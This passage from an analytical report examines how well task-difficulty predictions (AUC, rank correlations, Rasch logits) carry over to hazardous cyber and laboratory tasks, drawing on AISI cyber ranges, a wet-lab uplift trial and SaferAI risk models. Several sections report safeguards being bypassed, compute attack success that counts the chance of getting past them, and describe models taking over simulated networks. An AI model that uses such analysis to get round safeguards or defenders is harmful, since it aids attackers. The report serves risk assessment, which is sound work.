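Suppose a strong agent and a weak agent attempt the same 100 tasks. The strong one completes 80 and the weak one 20. A predictor gives every task the same difficulty, so every attempt by the strong agent gets the same high score and every attempt by the weak agent the same low score. The strong agent accounts for 80 of the 100 successes, and the weak agent for 80 of the 100 failures. A randomly chosen success therefore has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With probability 0.32, both attempts come from the same agent and their scores tie, which counts as half. The AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, although the predictor gives no information about which tasks are harder.

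Krsteski and Meyer show why this happens. The score of an attempt is the agent's ability minus the task's predicted difficulty, which they write with a hat to distinguish it from the fitted value. Let θ1 and b̂1 be the ability and predicted difficulty for a randomly chosen success, and θ2 and b̂2 those for a randomly chosen failure. Then:

AUC = P(θ1 − b̂1 > θ2 − b̂2) = P(θ1 − θ2 > b̂1 − b̂2)

In the second version, the left side of the inequality contains only the difference between the agents, and the right side contains only the predicted difference between the tasks. If every task has the same predicted difficulty, the right side is always 0. The AUC is then the chance that the agent that produced the success is stronger than the agent that produced the failure.

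They tested this on their collection of 17 benchmarks by keeping the agents' fitted abilities and changing only the difficulties.

| Difficulty given to each task | AUC | Rank correlation with fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the responses | 0.937 | 1 |
| Average for its benchmark | 0.806 | 0.519 |
| The same for every task | 0.715 | undefined |
| Shuffled at random | 0.610 | −0.011 |

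Predicting each task's difficulty from its benchmark's average alone closes 41% of the gap between a constant and the fitted difficulties, but it can't distinguish between two tasks from the same benchmark. It also produces a respectable rank correlation, so a rank correlation pooled across several benchmarks can mislead too. Krsteski and Meyer avoid this in their main results by measuring each task's difficulty relative to its own benchmark.

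Shuffling the difficulties among tasks makes them as uninformative as giving every task the same difficulty, but the AUC is 0.105 lower because the random differences between tasks obscure some of the real differences between agents. This gap is about as large as the improvement Ge and colleagues got from adding embeddings to their baseline on SWE-bench Verified. AUC can therefore change without any change in how informative the predicted difficulties are.

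The same mixing can also inflate accuracy figures for predicting whether a particular run by an agent will fail. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor that used only the task's difficulty, and no information about the run, had an AUC of 0.945 when all the runs were pooled, but exactly 0.5 among runs of the same task. More than 99.9% of the pooled comparisons were between different combinations of model and task, so the predictor could score well without ever distinguishing a successful run from a failed run of the same task.

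The results of Ge and colleagues are still informative. Their baseline already reflects the differences between agents, so the 0.123 of AUC that ratings and embeddings together add to it on SWE-bench Verified must come from information about the tasks. Each test also covers a single benchmark, so differences between benchmark averages can't improve the score. But there is no simple way to convert that gain in AUC into logits.

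Zhou and colleagues calculate a separate AUC for each language model, which is closer to what the analyst needs because she has one attacker's model in mind. But their AUC of 0.75 on hidden benchmarks doesn't give her an error in logits, and it also depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If half the questions were trivial and half impossible, a crude predictor could separate the two halves and score close to 1, while a much more precise predictor might score lower on questions of similar difficulty.

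### From rank correlation to logits

A correlation is easier to convert. If r is the linear correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, and SD is the standard deviation of the actual difficulties, the residual spread is:

s = SD × √(1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0, s equals SD, so the prediction is no better than guessing the average every time. As the correlation rises to 1, s falls to 0, slowly at first. At a correlation of 0.87, s is still half of SD.

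Krsteski and Meyer report rank correlations, so using their figures in this formula assumes that the rank and linear correlations are close. On that assumption, their correlation of 0.399 on held-out tasks leaves 92% of the original spread, and their 0.225 on held-out benchmarks leaves 97%. If the predicted and actual difficulties both followed bell curves, the linear correlations would be slightly higher, at 0.41 and 0.24, which would leave 91% and 97%. A few tasks with extreme difficulties could make the two kinds of correlation differ more.

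To express this in logits, the analyst needs SD. Krsteski and Meyer don't state it for any benchmark, but they give the difficulty of the two SWE-bench Verified tasks from OpenAI's audit in both units. One is at 2.58 logits, which is 1.46 standard deviations above the benchmark's average, and the other is at −2.35 logits, which is 0.51 standard deviations below it. The tasks are therefore 4.93 logits, or 1.97 standard deviations, apart, so one standard deviation is about 2.5 logits. Multiplying this by 92% and 97% gives a residual spread of about 2.3 logits on held-out tasks and 2.4 on held-out benchmarks.

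These estimates are rough because they apply correlations from the whole collection to a single benchmark, and difficulty may vary more or less in other benchmarks. But changing the regression method would hardly help. The best correlations in Krsteski and Meyer's comparison of methods are 0.475 on held-out tasks and 0.295 on held-out benchmarks, which would leave errors of 2.2 and 2.4 logits.

The two tasks also show how much errors of this size can change an agent's estimated chance of success. The predictor put the difficulty of both at 0.05 standard deviations above average, or about −0.95 logits. At that difficulty, an agent of average ability (0 on this scale) would have a 0.72 chance of completing either one. With the fitted difficulties, its chances are 0.07 and 0.91. Faulty and contaminated tasks like these are not typical, but if errors follow a bell curve with a residual spread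 of 2.4 logits, about a third of tasks would be at least 2.4 logits harder or easier than predicted.

The formula also assumes that the predictions vary by the right amount. A weak predictor's estimates should stay close to the average, as those from ridge regression tend to. If the predictions had a correlation of 0.225 with the actual difficulties but varied as widely as those difficulties, the error would be SD × √(2 − 2r), or about 3.1 logits, which is worse than guessing the average for every task. An analyst could make this mistake by asking an expert to spread tasks over a scale from 1 to 10, then stretching the scale to match the usual range of difficulty.

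Some of the residual spread may be noise in the fitted difficulties. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, tested how stable fitted difficulties are on 21 benchmarks. They fitted IRT to the answers of 12 language models, then refitted it with each model left out in turn. The average correlation between the original and refitted difficulties was 0.99, and the lowest for any benchmark was 0.91. Close agreement is partly inevitable, because each refit uses 11 of the same 12 models.

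The number of attempts also suggests that this noise is small. Krsteski and Meyer's data contain roughly 60 to 80 outcomes per task on average. With 70 outcomes and a success rate between 10% and 50%, the standard error of a fitted difficulty is about 0.2 to 0.4 logits, ignoring uncertainty about the agents' abilities. An error of 0.4 logits would account for only about 3% of the variance of a 2.4-logit residual. The noise is larger for tasks with few attempts and for tasks that no agent solved.

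A weak correlation can still be useful to a benchmark designer. If the correlation is 0.399 and she picks the 10% of candidate tasks with the highest predicted difficulty, they will average about 0.7 standard deviations harder than the full set of candidates, or 1.8 logits on SWE-bench Verified. This works because prediction errors partly cancel out over many tasks, which cannot happen with a single step.

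The same conversion can be used to compare human baseline times with predictions from text, since a linear correlation is the same in both directions. In Liu and colleagues' study, log time and fitted difficulty shared 81% of their variance on METR's tasks, so predicting difficulty from time would leave 44% of the spread in difficulty. In Krsteski and Meyer's more varied collection, the rank correlation between time and difficulty was 0.42, which would leave 91%. But METR's tasks vary so widely in length that the remaining 44% could still be a large error for one long task.

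### Errors that a whole group of tasks has in common

The residual spread describes how tasks of one kind scatter around their average. It leaves out any level error. For a task in a new group, the total error is:

actual difficulty − predicted difficulty = L + e

Here L is the level error, shared by the whole group, and e is the error specific to the task. The agent studies measure e or its effects on ranking, but not L.

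Krsteski and Meyer rescale difficulty within each benchmark, so their predictor never has to estimate how hard a new benchmark is overall. Sun and colleagues also rescale within each benchmark, setting the easiest question to 0 and the hardest to 1. This suits their purpose of finding gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty, but it gives the hardest question in a school test the same value as the hardest in a mathematics olympiad.

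Ge and colleagues do predict difficulty in logits, but their AUC stays the same if every predicted difficulty is off by the same amount. Suppose a predictor treated GSO tasks as if they were SWE-bench Verified tasks and so rated them all 3.8 logits too easy. The average GSO task has a fitted difficulty of 2.9, and GPT-5 has a fitted ability of 2.0. With a scaffold that neither helps nor hinders it, GPT-5's predicted chance of completing the average GSO task would be 0.95, but the fitted chance is 0.29.

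A real predictor's estimates might reflect some of this jump, because its ratings would presumably show that GSO tasks need more specialised knowledge. Ge and colleagues don't report how much of the jump their predictor's estimates reflected, but they could find out without running more agents by comparing the average predicted chance of success on GSO with the share of attempts that succeeded.

The benchmark averages in Krsteski and Meyer's demonstration give a rough idea of how large the level error could be. Their correlation of 0.519 with fitted difficulty suggests that about 27% of the variance in difficulty is between benchmarks, if the linear correlation is similar. If 2.5 logits is a typical spread within a benchmark, the averages would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 logits. An analyst with no information about the level of a new kind of task would then have a total error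 of about 2.8 logits instead of 2.4. Unlike e, the level error would not cancel out if she predicted many steps of the same kind.

### Measures that would reveal a level error

The most direct measure of the level error L is the average of actual minus predicted difficulty, in logits, for each held-out benchmark. Krsteski and Meyer's 17 benchmarks would give 17 such averages, enough for a first estimate of how large level errors tend to be. The average absolute error in logits would also rise if the level were wrong, but it would combine L with e. *DARE* tests absolute error, but only on software repair.

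Krsteski and Meyer do report an absolute error on held-out benchmarks, but for predicting human time from fitted difficulty. The rank correlation was higher on held-out benchmarks than on held-out tasks (0.46 versus 0.42), but the average error was also very slightly higher, so a better ranking does not guarantee smaller errors. This test provides little evidence about untried tasks because the fitted difficulties came from agents' attempts at those benchmarks.

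Calibration error can also reveal a level error if researchers report it separately for each new benchmark. Zhou and colleagues found low calibration error on hidden benchmarks, which is the most encouraging published evidence about level, although pooling the results may have masked larger errors on individual benchmarks.

A low calibration error is also not enough. Zhou and colleagues point out that predicting a model's average accuracy for every question gives good calibration on familiar data but an AUC of 0.5. The analyst needs a predictor that does well on both measures for a kind of task it has never seen.

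Park and colleagues measured something close to the level error when they predicted whole-benchmark scores from descriptions. GPT-5's predictions were more accurate than guessing the average, so a description contains some information about level. The result doesn't show whether the same method could separate an easy task from a hard one within a benchmark.

The table compares the main results from Zhou and colleagues on demand ratings, Ge and colleagues on coding-task ratings, Krsteski and Meyer on text and entropy, Liu and colleagues on human times, and Park and colleagues on benchmark descriptions.

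| Method | Test | Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | Hidden benchmarks, one model at a time | AUC 0.75, calibration error 0.04 | Ratings help to separate a model's successes from its failures | The calibration error for any one new benchmark |
| Coding-task ratings | SWE-bench Pro held out, many agents | AUC 0.696, against a baseline of 0.571 | Ratings add information about which tasks are harder | The error in logits, including the level error |
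| Text and entropy | Held-out benchmarks | Rank correlation 0.225 | The features weakly predict the order within a benchmark | The benchmark's average difficulty and spread |
| Human baseline time | METR's tasks, no held-out benchmark | 81% of variance shared with fitted difficulty | Time tracks difficulty across a very wide range of lengths | The error for a single long task or a new kind of work |
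| Benchmark description | Overall scores from published papers | Average error of about 15 points | A description gives some information about level | Differences between tasks, and accuracy when success is rare |

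## Why might hazardous tasks defy these predictions?

The accuracy figures come almost entirely from ordinary coding, mathematics and question-answering tasks. If threat-model tasks share features that these tasks lack, the predictions for all of them could be wrong in the same direction (a level error). The most direct test would use a held-out security benchmark. Krsteski and Meyer held out Cybench, but they published only the average result for all 17 benchmarks, and their data include too few Cybench tasks for a separate figure to be precise. The other evidence comes from attacks on simulated networks and from a laboratory trial.

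### When a model can but won't

A model may fail at a step because it lacks the ability or because it refuses to try. Only inability counts as difficulty in the sense of b. If a benchmark counts refusals as failures, its tasks look harder than they are. Suppose a model refuses 40% of attempts at a security task and completes half of the rest. Its recorded success rate is 0.3 instead of 0.5, which makes the fitted difficulty 0.85 logits too high. A predictor trained on many such tasks would underestimate the chances of success for an attacker who got past the safeguards.

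Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cybersecurity defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models, and that OpenAI was offering vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The recorded success rate for a step can therefore depend on who is asking.

Refusal is also easier to overcome than inability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a way round the safeguards of every system it examined for its first public report, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its testers needed to find a general way round a model's rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Attackers can also download an open-weight model and run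 it without oversight. AISI estimates that these models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

The analyst should therefore estimate the chance of success with the safeguards off, then multiply by the chance that the attacker gets past them. She should usually multiply once per attack, not once per step. Suppose each of three steps has a 0.4 chance of success if the model tries, and the attacker has a 0.5 chance of finding a way round the safeguards that works for all three. The attack then has a 0.5 × 0.4³ = 0.032 chance of success. Halving the probability of every step would give 0.2³ = 0.008, a quarter of the right answer.

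### Hands-on skill

A written description of laboratory work may list every action without showing how much practice each one takes. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with such work. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups: 77 used language models and the internet, and 76 used the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, so the trial measured the models' ability to help more than their tendency to refuse. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that model how a laboratory rebuilds a virus from its genetic sequence.

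The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The models available at the time had done far better on text-based tests. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), notes that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters recorded their predictions after the trial had begun but before they knew the results. The table shows median forecasts, with the error in logits in brackets.

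| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% (0.2) | 16% (1.2) |
| All forecasters | 12% (0.7) | 27% (1.9) |
| Virologists | 30% (1.8) | 40% (2.5) |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The work turned out harder than forecast in every case. The errors are larger for the group with language models, which suggests that forecasters gave too much weight to the models' performance on text. With only four or five successes per group, each result has a standard error of about 0.5 logits, so the sizes of the errors are uncertain. The trial's designers were more optimistic than the median forecaster, assuming success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% when they chose the sample size.

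But hands-on work isn't always harder than it looks. In one of the three core tasks, growing cells, 55% of the internet-only group succeeded, as did 69% of those with language models, although experts had expected it to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. The other two core tasks were harder than expected. In one of them, the hands-on work was only part of the difficulty, because the models also often gave participants wrong information. Adding the same number of logits to the difficulty of every laboratory task would have made the prediction for the cell task less accurate.

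Language models may still have helped participants in the trial. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the chance of completing all three tasks. The language-model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. These results partly fit the department's statement that AI systems help non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach, but the main outcome does not support it.

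The trial could also overstate or understate what would happen outside it. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But many participants may not have learned to use the models well, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and the models date from mid-2025.

The trial's forecasts came from people's judgement, so it did not test demand rubrics, human baseline times or regressions on text. It also measured people with AI help, not AI systems working alone. For a physical step, θ is the combined ability of the attacker and the model, which benchmarks that models take on their own do not measure.

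### A 32-step attack as a check on human time

AISI has built a simulated corporate network, called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of ten runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished in six of ten.

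METR gives Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. With a horizon of 16 hours and the slope of 0.86 from the earlier example, METR's formula gives the model a 45% chance of completing a 20-hour task. If that were its true chance, ten runs would produce three or fewer successes 27% of the time and six or more 26% of the time, so either result would be compatible with the formula.

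It would also have been compatible with almost anything else. The 20-hour figure is an estimate, and METR found that one in five such estimates is off by more than a factor of 4. The table shows the predicted chance of success if the true human time is 5, 20 or 80 hours, for three values of the horizon.

| Human time | Horizon of 8.5 hours | Horizon of 16 hours | Horizon of 55 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
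| 5 hours | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 20 hours | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 80 hours | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

The slope is another guess, since it does not come from Mythos Preview's own results. METR's horizon also covers software and machine learning as well as security. The success rate depends on AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per run, because the model's performance was still improving at that limit. Finally, the comparison was made after the fact, when the analyst already knew which assumptions fit.

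AISI's results on single security tasks fit the formula less well, because Mythos Preview did better than the formula predicts. Six of these tasks take an expert eight to 12 hours, though most of these times are estimates. The model completed all six on every attempt, although AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task. With a 16-hour horizon, the formula gives a 0.64 chance of success on an eight-hour task and 0.56 on a 12-hour one. Even with a 55-hour horizon, it gives only 0.79 for the 12-hour task.

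The same model succeeded in at most six of its ten runs at the 20-hour attack. With a slope of 0.86, going from 12 to 20 hours should lower the log-odds of success by only 0.44, which would reduce a 0.95 chance of success to 0.92.

The gap may arise because the model must complete many steps in a row. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 30% of its runs, and a 98.4% chance to finish 60%. A small error in predicting success at each step would therefore cause a large error in predicting success at the whole attack.

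Other models show a similar gap between single tasks and long attacks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's single tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the 32-step attack, The Decoder reports. An analyst relying on its single-task results would overestimate its chance of finishing the attack. AISI considers the long-attack results weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks, and it cannot tell whether a model fails because it lacks security skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

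*CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber capabilities, likewise reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to combine them or recover from their own mistakes. If so, tests of single tasks would overestimate what models can do in a real attack, though the paper concludes that such tests underestimate the risk.

### Defenders who react

The Last Ones has no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. A predictor trained on results from such networks would overestimate an attacker's chances against a company that monitors its network. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added language-model defenders to simulated networks. AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time without the defenders and 0% to 55% with them. So defenders can greatly reduce an attacker's success,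 but some defended networks were easier to break into than some undefended ones.

A software-repair task can be given a single difficulty because it is the same for every agent that attempts it, but a defended network changes in response to the attacker, and its difficulty depends on who is defending it. The analyst could add the defender's ability to the difficulty term b in the Rasch formula. To estimate how much to add, she would need records of attacks on defenders of known skill, but such records are scarce. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for more tests with active defenders but notes that they are much more complex and expensive.

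Skill at avoiding detection may also not improve along with other security skills. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85% success at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the newer GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. On evasion tasks, the two models scored 51% and 52%. If one ability governed both kinds of task, an improvement that raised 85% to 95% would raise 51% to about 78%. This calculation treats all tasks of one kind as equally hard, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that an analyst should measure evasion separately.

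AISI has since tested models on a better-protected network called Zero Energy, which has automated security software but no human or AI defenders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, took over the network in every completed run. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The effect of a good human team is still unmeasured.

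### More than one route to the goal

AISI did not plant a route through Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own. A mistake in the network's set-up let them reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Anyone rating Zero Energy's difficulty from its design would have assumed that the models had to break into the outer systems first.

A goal with several routes is easier to reach than one would predict from a single route. Suppose there are three routes, each with a 0.2 chance of success, and the attacker can try them all. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49, the same as lowering the difficulty of a single route by 1.3 logits. The gain is smaller if the same missing skill would block all three, or if a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

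A step may also be easier than its description implies because an attacker finds part of the work already done. RAND saw one AI model save time and money by using progress that a different model had left in a system.

### Vague descriptions and unclear success

People who write about hazardous tasks often leave out details to avoid helping attackers. If the analyst's description omits some demands of the real step, a demand rubric will tend to rate the step too low. If the text contains little information, a regression will predict a difficulty near the average of its training tasks, which underestimates hard steps and overestimates easy ones.

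If the attacker doesn't have the details either, finding them is part of the task. Hong and colleagues gave participants only high-level goals and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, which probably contributed to the low success rates. But missing instructions don't always stop a model, since the models that took over Zero Energy received only an objective.

It may also be unclear what counts as success. The models in Zero Energy had to recover one specific piece of data, so checking the result was easy. For one task, Hong and colleagues had to set a threshold for how much of a product participants made. They lowered the threshold to a fifth of its original value after the trial, but before they knew which results came from which group. METR warns in its post that success is even harder to define for research that nobody has done before.

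An error in defining the task can make the predicted difficulty too high or too low. The hazardous step is easier than predicted if the benchmark's scoring was stricter than the attacker's needs. It can also be harder than predicted, because capturing a flag in a security contest confirms that the model has succeeded, while an attacker may get no such confirmation and carry on with a faulty result.

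### Harder than anything in the records

Very hard tasks are rare in the training data, so predictors will tend to underestimate the difficulty of the hardest threat-model tasks. Human experts also have more trouble with very hard tasks. When Murray and colleagues asked nine security specialists how much AI would help an attacker, the estimates varied more when they referred to harder benchmark tasks.

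A task may also be close to within reach even though every model so far has failed it. No model could complete AISI's expert-level security tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. Sol's failures alone could not have shown how close the task was. Sol would fail ten runs in a row 83% of the time if the task's difficulty were 4 logits above its ability, and almost 100% of the time if it were 8 logits above. A model 6 logits stronger than Sol would have an 88% chance of success in the first case and 12% in the second.

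## How do published risk models rank tasks by difficulty?

An analyst can rank benchmark tasks by difficulty and ask experts what success on each one would mean for an attacker, which avoids having to predict the difficulty of a hazardous step. SaferAI, an AI risk management research organisation, took this approach in the nine cyberattack models it published in December 2025. The attacks range from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state.

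### From a benchmark task to an attack step

Murray and colleagues multiply the frequency of each type of attack by its chance of success and the damage it does. They split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. They take the attack's steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of 14 attacker objectives.

The modellers first estimate each number in the risk model for attackers without AI. They then pair most of the numbers with one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For each of several benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, the modellers ask experts what the number would be if that task were the hardest the attacker's AI model could solve. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that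 the true value lies between those two limits.

Suppose an expert gives a step a 0.30 chance of success without AI. With a model's help, the expert's estimate is 0.32 if the hardest task the model can solve is the first of five, and 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70 for the second through fifth. If a new model can solve tasks up to the third, the analyst enters 0.45. A simulation then repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them to estimate a range of possible yearly harm.

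The ranking keeps the number of questions manageable. Without it, the expert would need to consider all 31 combinations of the five tasks that a model might solve. For a ransomware attack with ten factors, that would mean 310 estimates instead of 50. Murray and colleagues therefore made a clear order of difficulty one of their conditions when they chose from 24 benchmarks.

### What "the hardest task it can solve" assumes

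In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues define the hardest task a model can do as the hardest one it solves more than 90% of the time. They assume that the model can also solve every easier task and will mostly fail at harder ones.

In the Rasch formula, a 0.9 chance of success requires an ability 2.2 logits above the task's difficulty. If the model mostly fails at the next task, that task's difficulty must be above its ability, so the two tasks are more than 2.2 logits apart. For this to hold between every two adjacent tasks in a ranking of 47, the difficulties would have to span more than 100 logits. On SWE-bench Verified, one standard deviation of difficulty is only about 2.5 logits. A real model will therefore solve many tasks on some attempts and not on others. Choosing a few widely spaced tasks makes the assumption more reasonable, but a ranking does not show how far apart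 the tasks are.

### Ordering the tasks

For Cybench, Murray and colleagues use first-solve time, which they acknowledge is a noisy measure of difficulty. BountyBench has no equivalent, and they found that substitutes such as the size of the reward did not always match the tasks' relative difficulty. Models' success rates would probably not have helped much either. The best agent the researchers knew of had found only five of the flaws, so many of the others would have been tied at or near zero.

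They therefore had a language model rank the BountyBench tasks in four ways. It gave each task a difficulty score and estimated how long a person would need to complete it. It also picked the easiest task from the full set, removed it and repeated this until no tasks were left. Finally, it did the same but picked the hardest task each time.

They merged the four lists with a Borda count, a voting method that adds up each candidate's positions. Suppose the tasks were four kitchen jobs, with 1 for the easiest and 4 for the hardest:

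| Task | Difficulty score | Human time | Easiest removed first | Hardest removed first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boil an egg | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Bake bread | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Make a soufflé | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Build a gingerbread house | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 14 |

The gingerbread house ranks as the hardest by one point. The methodology paper describes the same procedure without the list of human times. Leaving out that list here would give the house 10 points and the soufflé 11, reversing their order.

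The final ranking has no error bar, so it doesn't show that the top two places were nearly tied or that the lists disagreed about the soufflé. It also doesn't show how much harder one task is than another. The totals don't measure this either, since the egg would score 4 whether it was slightly or far easier than the bread. If one language model produces all four lists, the same errors may appear in all of them.

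To check the ranking, Murray and colleagues asked a security expert to order some of the tasks. The main text of the methodology paper describes the agreement between expert and automated rankings as high but gives no figure. It names Kendall's W as a suitable measure, which runs from 0 to 1. For two rankings without ties, W is related to the rank correlation ρ as follows:

W = (1 + ρ) / 2

Two unrelated rankings have a W of 0.5, and a W of 0.8 means a rank correlation of only 0.6. Even close agreement with an expert would be indirect evidence about difficulty, because the methodology paper defines difficulty by how often a representative sample of models succeeds.

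### Fitting a real model into the ranking

The best BountyBench agent, which ran OpenAI's o3, had found the flaws ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. To convert this into a single level, Murray and colleagues added these ranks to get 113, then counted how many ranks, starting from 1, they could add together without passing that total. The first 14 ranks add up to 105 and the first 15 to 120, so they treated the agent as able to solve every task up to task 14. It had solved only two of those 14 tasks, along with three ranked as much harder.

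The agent also had three attempts at each task. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time has a 66% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts, but the experts' estimates assume a success rate above 90%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that these results slightly overstate the agent's ability and that the procedure is imperfect.

The five successes also allow a rough test of the ranking. If the agent failed at all 42 other tasks, the ranking has an AUC of only 0.53. But with so few successes the standard error is about 0.14, so the ranking may be considerably better.

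Using only a few tasks adds a further error. Murray and colleagues estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve Cybench tasks that took the fastest human team up to 45 minutes. But the human experts had judged only five Cybench tasks, and the hardest of these under 45 minutes had taken 11 minutes. The version of the risk model that uses the experts' judgments therefore rates Claude as able to solve tasks of only up to 11 minutes.

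On BountyBench, the human experts had also judged five tasks, and Murray and colleagues looked for the hardest of these below task 14. Their written procedure lists the chosen task as rank 13, but their table of selected tasks lists it as rank 16. If its rank were 16, the task would be above the limit, and the rule would have selected the task ranked 3 instead.

### Nine experts, two rounds

Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts considered one of the nine models, which describes a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. They made their estimates separately, discussed them online in a session led by superforecasters, and then estimated again.

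The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, but disagreement about the probabilities of the attack steps showed no such trend. Murray and colleagues point out that probabilities cannot exceed 1, which may limit how far apart the estimates can be.

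An expert whose answer is far from the group's average should usually be less certain. Murray and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each expert's distance from the average and the width of that expert's plausible range. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were about as confident in unusual answers as in typical ones.

A better difficulty ranking would not solve another problem raised in the discussion. One BountyBench task might be better evidence of a model's ability to help an attacker gain access than harder tasks are, because it was closer to the kind of flaw the attacker would exploit. The method uses a single order for both a task's difficulty and its relevance to an attack step, which are different properties.

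For the other eight attacks, Murray and colleagues replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five different security specialists. On the ransomware attack, its probabilities were on average within 6% of the human estimates and always within 15%, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. It sometimes predicted that a model would help less if it could solve a harder task, although that model was supposed to be able to solve all the easier tasks too. Murray and colleagues suggest that its predictions may have reflected the tasks' relevance, or a more accurate assessment of their difficulty than the ranking.

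They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage, but consider the results useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first.

### An earlier study of a single step

SaferAI had tried the approach on one step in March 2025. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with an AI model's help, assuming a 25% chance without AI. The experts judged five Cybench tasks with first-solve times of 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes. A ranking spaces these tasks evenly, but the second took six times as long as the first, and the fifth only 1.35 times as long as the fourth.

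The experts worked in two groups during a two-hour workshop. Seven completed all five tasks, and Murray and colleagues excluded two of these experts for misunderstanding the question. For a model that could solve the fourth task, the three remaining experts in one group gave the criminals a 55% to 60% chance of success, while the two in the other group gave 33%.

The first group thought many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The second thought such puzzles are too isolated from the messy work of real malware development to show much. A more accurate ranking would not settle their disagreement, which was about what success on a benchmark means.

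Between the first task and the fourth, the average estimate rose from 28% to 58% in the more pessimistic group (an increase of 1.3 in log-odds) and from 25.5% to 33% in the other (0.4). METR's formula with a slope of 0.86 would raise the log-odds by 3.1 if an agent's time horizon grew by the same factor of 35. Both groups therefore expected the model's skill to matter much less for this step than it would for a task the model did alone.

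The experts also questioned the difficulty ranking. One lowered an estimate from 45% to 40% between the second and third tasks because the third seemed more tedious and needed less creativity, although it had taken the fastest team three times as long. Some felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty, so the ranking may have produced part of the upward trend in estimates.

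### Panels made of language models

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated both SaferAI studies with panels of language models in place of human experts. The panels agreed with the experts on most quantities. One disagreement in the ransomware study came from an ambiguous question, and the estimates became consistent after Lorenz and Fritz clarified it.

Lorenz and Fritz also tested the panels against known results. The panels were given other agents' scores and predicted an agent's success rate on a whole benchmark or one type of task. For the two strongest language models, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.91 to 0.98. It fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym, another security benchmark, when the names of the agents and the benchmark were hidden. Revealing the agents' names restored most of the accuracy, but describing the benchmark barely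 helped.

The panels therefore relied mainly on what they knew about the agents. Like a high AUC that comes from differences between agents, the strong correlations are little evidence that a panel could predict how difficult an untried step would be.

### Other approaches to risk

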